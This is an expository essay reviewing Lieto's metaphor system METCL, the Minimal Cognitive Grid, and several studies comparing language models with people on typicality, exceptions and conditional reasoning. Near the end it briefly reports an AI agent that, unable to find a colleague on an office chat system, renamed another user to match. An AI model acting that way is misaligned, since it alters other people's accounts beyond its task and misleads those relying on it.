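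MetaNet, a catalogue of metaphors that linguists compiled by hand, files the sentence "The epidemic of poverty is spreading in America", for example, under the general metaphor "poverty is a disease". METCL builds a prototype of each concept, with a score for each property, from ConceptNet, the network of commonsense statements that also helped to fill Dual PECCS. "Disease" gets "infectious" (0.909) and "illness" (0.904), and "poverty" gets "financial condition" (0.865) and "undesirable" (0.833). TCL then combines the two prototypes, with the target, "poverty", as head and the source, "disease", as modifier. The resulting "poverty-disease" has some properties of each, including "infectious", "illness" and "financial condition".

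"Infectious" is a good choice, since the sentence is about poverty spreading. "Illness" is more a synonym for disease than a property of it. METCL relies partly on a measure of how similar words are in meaning, and a near-synonym will score well on that measure whether or not it helps explain the metaphor.

METCL also needs someone to mark the source and target in each sentence beforehand. For a person, working out what is being compared with what can be a large part of understanding a new metaphor.

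### The tests against language models

Lieto and colleagues first counted how often METCL could produce a combination. It did so for 441 of 448 sentences in a dataset they assembled from three existing collections, and for 459 of MetaNet's 831 example sentences. In 261 of the MetaNet examples, the source or the target isn't stated explicitly, so METCL couldn't combine them. These counts don't measure the quality of the combinations.

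They then gave the MetaNet sentences to several language models, with the source and target marked, and asked them to choose the matching metaphor from MetaNet's catalogue or answer "other". They repeated the test after adding METCL's generated metaphors to the catalogue. Precision is the share of a model's classifications that were correct. The models were tested both without worked examples (zero-shot) and with some (few-shot).

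| Model | Zero-shot precision | With METCL's classes | Few-shot precision | With METCL's classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.58% | 55.33% | 38.61% | 49.17% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 42.70% | 55.71% | 34.92% | 43.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.81% | 52.82% | 48.56% | 48.16% |
| ELECTRA small | 12.52% | 47.77% | not tested | not tested |
| Lookup in MetaNet, no language model | 63.91% | 63.91% | not tested | not tested |

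Every sentence in the test was a metaphor, so the test measures how well a model can fit known metaphors into a catalogue. Lieto and colleagues call this metaphor identification, which they define as distinguishing metaphorical language from literal. But METCL has no step that checks for literal meaning, and would presumably combine "penguin" with "kitchen" if someone marked those words.

The improvement looks large for GPT-4o, but it is hard to interpret because Lieto and colleagues don't explain how they scored a model that chose one of the added classes. The correct answer MetaNet gives for each of its examples is always one of its original metaphors, so they must have used some other standard to count an added class as correct.

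METCL appears to have built the added classes from the same sentences that the models then had to classify. If so, each added class would naturally count as the correct answer for the sentence it came from. A model could then succeed by matching words, without understanding the metaphor. Given a sentence with "epidemic" and "poverty" marked, for example, it would only have to find the class made from those two words.

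ELECTRA's result fits this suspicion. The model has 14 million parameters, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion. It classified about 104 of the 831 sentences correctly with MetaNet alone and about 397 with METCL's classes added, close to DeepSeek-R1's 412. It seems much more likely that the longer list of options contained many easy matches than that it made so small a model nearly as good at metaphor as DeepSeek-R1. The lookup method's result didn't change, but that isn't evidence either way, because the method searches only MetaNet's own categories.

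A useful control would be to add classes made of only the two marked words, without running TCL, and see whether the scores rise as much. If they did, the logic would have contributed nothing to the improvement. Testing the added classes on new sentences would also help.

### The small gain for the strongest model

DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate of the language models on the original catalogue, and METCL helped it least. In the zero-shot test, its correct classifications rose from 408 to 412, while GPT-4o's rose by 135. DeepSeek-R1's precision rose by two points, mainly because it classified 23 fewer sentences. In the few-shot test, it got about five more right but also made more mistakes, so its precision fell by 0.4 points.

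DeepSeek-R1 was still wrong on about half the sentences it classified, so a lack of room to improve doesn't explain why METCL's classes barely helped it. Perhaps it kept choosing MetaNet's general metaphors where GPT-4o switched to the more specific new ones, but Lieto and colleagues report only totals, so one can't check this.

Three large models, all from 2024 or early 2025, are too few to establish a trend. Still, if TCL could supply an ability to combine concepts that language models lacked, it would probably help the best of them. These results give no good reason to expect TCL to help stronger models.

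### What people thought of the combinations

The human test is closer to what TCL was designed for. Seventy people, mostly researchers and students, rated from 1 to 10 how well METCL's lists of properties conveyed the meaning of a metaphor. Across 630 metaphors, the mean rating was 5.99, with a standard deviation of 2.41. Combinations built from the words of a sentence were rated slightly higher (6.14 on average) than those built from MetaNet's general metaphors (5.87).

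Lieto and colleagues describe the combinations as generally accepted, but "slightly better than middling" would be more accurate, since the middle of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5. The bigger problem is that the raters had nothing to compare the combinations with. A list written by a person or a language model might have scored 6 or 9, and so might the uncombined properties of "disease" from ConceptNet. Without a comparison to those uncombined properties, the ratings can't show that TCL improved on the concepts it started with.

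On their web page, Lieto and Pozzato nevertheless present METCL's results as experimental support for the theory that metaphors are categorisations. The tests can't provide that support, because they included no system that applied a rival theory to the same data. Stefano Zoia, METCL's third author, has also described metaphor as more than the combination of two concepts. *Meanings are like Onions* (Cappa, Lippolis and Zoia, 2025) treats the blending of concepts as the middle of three layers, between the context of a sentence and what the speaker is trying to do with it. Zoia is now working on a system that combines logics of this kind with large language models.

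## Have large language models closed the gap?

A language model might answer commonsense questions as people do but reach the answers in a completely different way. Most independent tests examine the answers, while Lieto's recent work with Alessio Donvito, of the University of Bari, studies how the models reach them.

### Exceptions and metaphors: two early results

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested something close to the penguin in the kitchen. They asked seven medium-sized open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, whether general statements such as "Birds fly" are true. When a model agreed, they told it about an exception, "Penguins don't fly", and asked again. Most people would still say that birds fly, although someone who takes the sentence to mean that every bird flies would have to reject it.

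All seven models agreed less often after the exception. In a more abstract version, with sentences such as "Birds have property P", four of them stopped agreeing altogether. Leidinger and colleagues describe this behaviour as in line with human nonmonotonic reasoning. But they write in their introduction that a classical reasoner would reject "Birds fly" on learning about penguins, so the result seems to suggest classical reasoning instead.

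It doesn't show that the models were reasoning classically either. They also agreed less often after a supporting example, such as "Owls fly", and after irrelevant remarks about hoes cutting grass. The fact that owls fly is no reason to doubt that birds do. Perhaps the models treated the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. The test also covers only part of what the flatmate did. It checks whether a model still accepts a general statement after being given an exception, but not whether it would withdraw its conclusion about a particular bird.

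Language models had already done better with metaphors. In 2023 Nicholas Ichien, Dušan Stamenković and Keith Holyoak compared GPT-4's interpretations of literary metaphors with those of college students, and judges preferred GPT-4's.

### Which members of a category come to mind

Psychologists often measure typicality by asking people to list members of a category and counting how many people mention each one. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) compared such lists from speakers of five languages with typicality ratings by GPT-4o-mini for eight categories, including animals, fruits and vehicles. They told the model to answer as a 35-year-old living in the relevant country and had it rate each item ten times.

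On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average correlation between the model and people was 0.74 for French, 0.69 for English, 0.46 for German, 0.44 for Spanish and 0.17 for Portuguese. English and French speakers correlated with each other at 0.71, though on a smaller set of items. An older method based on word vectors averaged only 0.29 across 16 categories.

The low Portuguese figure may be weak evidence about the model. The Portuguese lists came from children aged 3 to 12, but Gupta and colleagues compared them with those of a simulated adult. The German lists came from just 20 people, who had no time limit.

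Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, found much less agreement between people and models about narrower categories. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs or drinking glasses, and gave eight open models the same task. They compared the five kinds that came most readily to people with each model's top five. The best model, Nemo-12B, matched 24% of the human answers.

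For dogs, the Italians' top five were the labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. Nemo-12B's top five had the beagle and Siberian husky instead of the dachshund and chihuahua, which is hardly a failure of common sense. The models also made real mistakes, such as inventing a "geranium with rosemary leaves". But Llama-3.1-70B listed 26 real kinds of orchid, while people listed 5.

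Pedrotti and colleagues also tested whether the models gave a higher probability to a sentence about the kind people thought of most readily than to one about the kind they thought of least readily. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 73% of the categories with few kinds and 61% of those with many, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT models because they couldn't obtain the probabilities they needed. The results for GPT-4o-mini came from a different model, a different task and broader categories, so these findings don't contradict them.

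### Agreeing with the majority

Commonsense questions don't always have a correct answer, so Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) used majority opinion as their standard in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They collected ratings from 2,046 people and 35 models on 4,407 statements. For each statement, respondents said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most people would. A respondent's score combines how often they agreed with the majority and how often they correctly predicted the majority's opinion.

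Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, ranked above 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus ranked above only about a third.

This is a test of shared opinion more than of reasoning. One of the statements was "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and 12 of the 21 people who rated it agreed. Claude 3 Opus disagreed but correctly predicted that most people would agree. It lost credit for disagreeing, although plenty of sensible people would also disagree. Almost all the models did better on statements of fact and statements about the physical world, which are closer to Lieto's examples of birds and dogs.

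### Reading between the lines

The most recent of these tests is about what people infer from "if". Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. The models, tested in October and November 2025, included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

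In one example, Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50", and nobody mows the lawn. When asked whether Paul got the money, people answered "no" more than 88% of the time in cases like this, although Mary never said he couldn't earn it another way. In another example, she says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", and John isn't hungry. People answered that there is pizza anyway 57% of the time. Neither conclusion follows deductively, so both belong to commonsense reasoning as Lieto defines it.

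Most of the models applied one rule to both kinds of sentence. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used strict logic, under which nothing follows about the money or the pizza. Eight others read every "if" as "only if", which gives the usual human answer about Paul but the wrong one about the pizza. One of these, Llama 3.3, gave the expected answer in 97% of cases like Paul's and 17% of those like John's.

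In 2023 Caselli, Lieto and colleagues thought large language models were most obviously weak in elementary logic. Two years later, some of the strongest models differed from people by being too logical. It is debatable whether that shows a lack of common sense. The researchers asked what was true "based on what Mary says", which encourages a strict reading, and they seem to have marked "one can't tell" as wrong. People also failed to give the expected answer about the pizza 43% of the time.

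None of these studies includes models released in the second half of 2026, and the failures of older models aren't good evidence about newer ones. The 2025 and 2026 studies show that models agree with people considerably but unevenly. They don't directly test the reasoning Lieto has worked on most, because none of their tasks requires a model to assume that a bird flies and then withdraw that assumption.

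### The Minimal Cognitive Grid

A language model whose answers always matched people's still wouldn't be a structural model in Lieto's sense, because that depends on how the model produces its answers. He treats functional and structural models as two ends of a scale. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener joked in 1945 that the best model of a cat is "another, or preferably the same, cat", and only a copy of the original can be at the structural end.

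The Minimal Cognitive Grid is Lieto's method for placing systems on this scale. It has three dimensions:

- The functional/structural ratio measures how far a system's mechanisms follow a theory of how people do the task.
- Generality measures how many kinds of task it can do.
- Performance match measures how closely its accuracy, errors and speed resemble people's.

In *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models...*, Donvito and Lieto (2026) quantified these dimensions. They compared METCL and language models with two older programs, SME and CogSketch. SME, the Structure-Mapping Engine, implements the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory that an analogy matches the relations in one domain with those in another. For example, it can infer that heat flows from hot coffee to an ice cube by analogy with water flowing from high pressure to low. CogSketch uses SME to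 compare drawings.

Donvito and Lieto chose six constraints, four from Gentner's theory and two from the theory that metaphors are categorisations. Each system either meets a constraint or doesn't.

| Constraint | What the system must do | Weight | Systems credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one mapping | Match each item with at most one other | 0.1 | SME, CogSketch |
| Parallel connectivity | When relations match, match the things they relate | 0.1 | SME, CogSketch |
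| Systematicity | Prefer connected relations to isolated ones | 0.3 | SME, CogSketch |
| Inferential projection | Draw new conclusions about the target | 0.1 | SME, CogSketch, language models |
| Categorisation | Put the target in a category based on the source | 0.3 | METCL |
| Property selection | Transfer only the relevant properties | 0.1 | METCL |

If $s_i$ is 1 when a system meets constraint $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the weight, the structural score and the ratio are

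$$S=\sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad FSR=\frac{1-S}{S+0.01}$$

The 0.01 prevents division by zero. SME and CogSketch get a structural score of 0.6, METCL 0.4 and language models 0.1. A lower ratio means a more structural system, so Donvito and Lieto invert it and rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which gives $(S+0.01)/1.01$, almost exactly the original $S$.

Half of the generality score is for sensory and motor abilities, where every system gets zero. Language models get full marks for the other half, which covers numbers, reasoning, vision and language. The performance match is based on accuracy and, where data exist, whether a system's errors resemble people's. Donvito and Lieto had too little data to include speed. The structural part makes up half of the overall score, and generality and performance match make up a quarter each.

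| System | Structural (rescaled) | Generality | Performance match | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogSketch | 0.606 | 0.125 | 0.923 | 0.565 |
| SME | 0.606 | 0.063 | 0.923 | 0.549 |
| METCL | 0.407 | 0.125 | 0.714 | 0.413 |
| Language models | 0.109 | 0.500 | 0.578 | 0.324 |

### Does the ranking hold up?

Lieto presents the grid as less subjective than the Turing test, according to a notice in *ACM Computing Reviews* that his publisher quotes. But the structural scores depend heavily on his and Donvito's choices. The constraints from Gentner's theory have a combined weight of 0.6, and those from the categorisation theory have 0.4. SME and METCL each implement one theory completely, so each program's score is the weight of its theory. These scores don't show that SME works more like a human mind than METCL does. A program would have to implement both rival accounts of metaphor to score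 1.

All-or-nothing scoring is also a problem for language models, because their structural score of 0.1 mostly reflects a lack of evidence. Donvito and Lieto write that the evidence doesn't settle whether these models meet the systematicity constraint, and they call categorisation an open question. Yet they score both as zero, along with property selection. If language models turned out to meet all three, their structural score would rise to 0.8, well above SME's.

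The paper is also inconsistent about inferential projection. In the text, Donvito and Lieto say that METCL meets this constraint and that language models behave as if they implement it but don't. In the table, they give credit to language models and none to METCL. Following the text strictly would raise METCL to 0.5 and lower language models to 0. METCL's mark is debatable, because it gives "poverty" the new property "infectious" but without the mapping between relations that Gentner's theory requires. Either way, the overall ranking stays the same.

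The performance scores are harder to defend, because a system can score higher if nobody has tested whether its errors are like people's. Nobody has tested METCL for this, so Donvito and Lieto score it on accuracy alone. They compare its average rating of 5.99 with an assumed human score of 10 out of 10, and give it 0.714. GPT-4 came within seven percentage points of real people in matching one-sentence stories, but they give it only 0.468 because they judged its errors to be unlike people's.

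They also mark Llama's errors on Raven's matrices, a test of visual patterns, as unlike people's, although they report a similarity in the text. Changing that mark would raise Llama's score on the test from 0.436 to about 0.94, slightly above the 0.923 for SME and CogSketch.

Lieto helped build METCL, so he is ranking his own system against its rivals. He and Donvito do publish alternative weightings. In one, which weights the three dimensions equally and gives less weight to sensory and motor abilities, language models overtake METCL by 0.496 to 0.440. Donvito and Lieto call this result "paradoxical" and treat it as a reason to prefer their original weights. But if they reject a weighting because language models do well under it, the ranking can't be independent evidence that language models are less human-like.

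The language models in the comparison are mainly GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with some results for others such as Llama and Flan-T5. Donvito and Lieto say they found no systematic tests of analogy and metaphor for newer systems such as GPT-5.2, so their ranking is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Why a low structural score doesn't mean a model can't do the task

Donvito and Lieto keep structure and performance separate because a system can give human-level answers without working the way humans do. In their figures, Llama solved 88% of Raven's matrices, compared with 73% for the median person in the best-performing age group. SME has a much higher structural score than language models, but it can't do arithmetic or read ordinary text.

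A more convincing way to study how a model works is to change a problem slightly and see what happens. Donvito and Lieto cite an experiment by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, who gave people and GPT-4 puzzles about letter sequences, some with a reordered alphabet. People got 75.3% right and GPT-4 got 45.2%. This suggests that GPT-4 relied more than people did on patterns familiar from its training.

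People's most common mistake was to apply a different but plausible rule. This accounted for 39% of their errors, compared with 6% of GPT-3's and 22% of GPT-4's. GPT-4's errors were more human-like than GPT-3's, although its designers hadn't built in a psychological theory of analogy, so a model's design isn't enough to tell us what it has learned to do.

### Language, explicit knowledge or cognitive constraints

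In her 2022 essay *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yejin Choi argued for a different remedy from Lieto's. She wrote that formal logic is too limited for intuitive inferences, and that machines should learn to generate these inferences in ordinary language. Choi also helped produce the collection of about 650 general statements and 19,000 examples and exceptions that Leidinger and colleagues used. Anyone can add "Penguins don't fly" to such a collection without choosing the degree of belief and head concept that TCL requires.

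Sentences can express almost any exception, which is a big advantage over a fixed list of properties. But a model also has to use them consistently, and the seven models that Leidinger and colleagues tested did not. Choi doesn't think scale alone is enough either.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis are more sceptical about learning from text. In *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, written around the end of 2024, they argue that common sense has not emerged from training on ever more data. Davis had found a model that apparently treated the earth as visible to an astronaut on the far side of the moon. They also describe an AI agent that couldn't find a colleague on an office chat system, so it renamed another user to match. They accept that newer models no longer made GPT-3's specific mistakes, but say that new mistakes keep appearing because nobody has solved the underlying problem.

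That argument depends on each generation of models making new mistakes, and these came from 2024 systems. Marcus and Davis want AI researchers to work directly on reasoning about objects in space and time. Their proposal has something in common with Lieto's programme, but typicality wouldn't fix their examples, because a prototype of an astronaut doesn't include what is visible from the far side of the moon.

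Reviews of Lieto's 2021 book have been sympathetic to his programme but also point to its difficulties. Petricca (2021), in *Recensioni*, praises the book and thinks the grid works well. He also reports the book's finding that IBM's Watson and DeepMind's AlphaGo are impossible to assess as cognitive systems, because their designers didn't follow the approach it recommends. Much the same difficulty arises with language models in the 2026 ranking.

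Bianchini (2023), in *Book Reviews*, says the strongest assumption behind this kind of modelling is that researchers can identify the relevant constraints. The choice between two theories of metaphor shows how hard that can be. Bianchini thinks such constraints are useful for explaining the mind and for building machines, such as social robots, that interact well with people. This is a more modest case for imitating human cognition than the claim that it improves AI in general. It applies to a household robot, which needs to understand why someone mentions the pizza in the oven, but not to a program that checks proofs.
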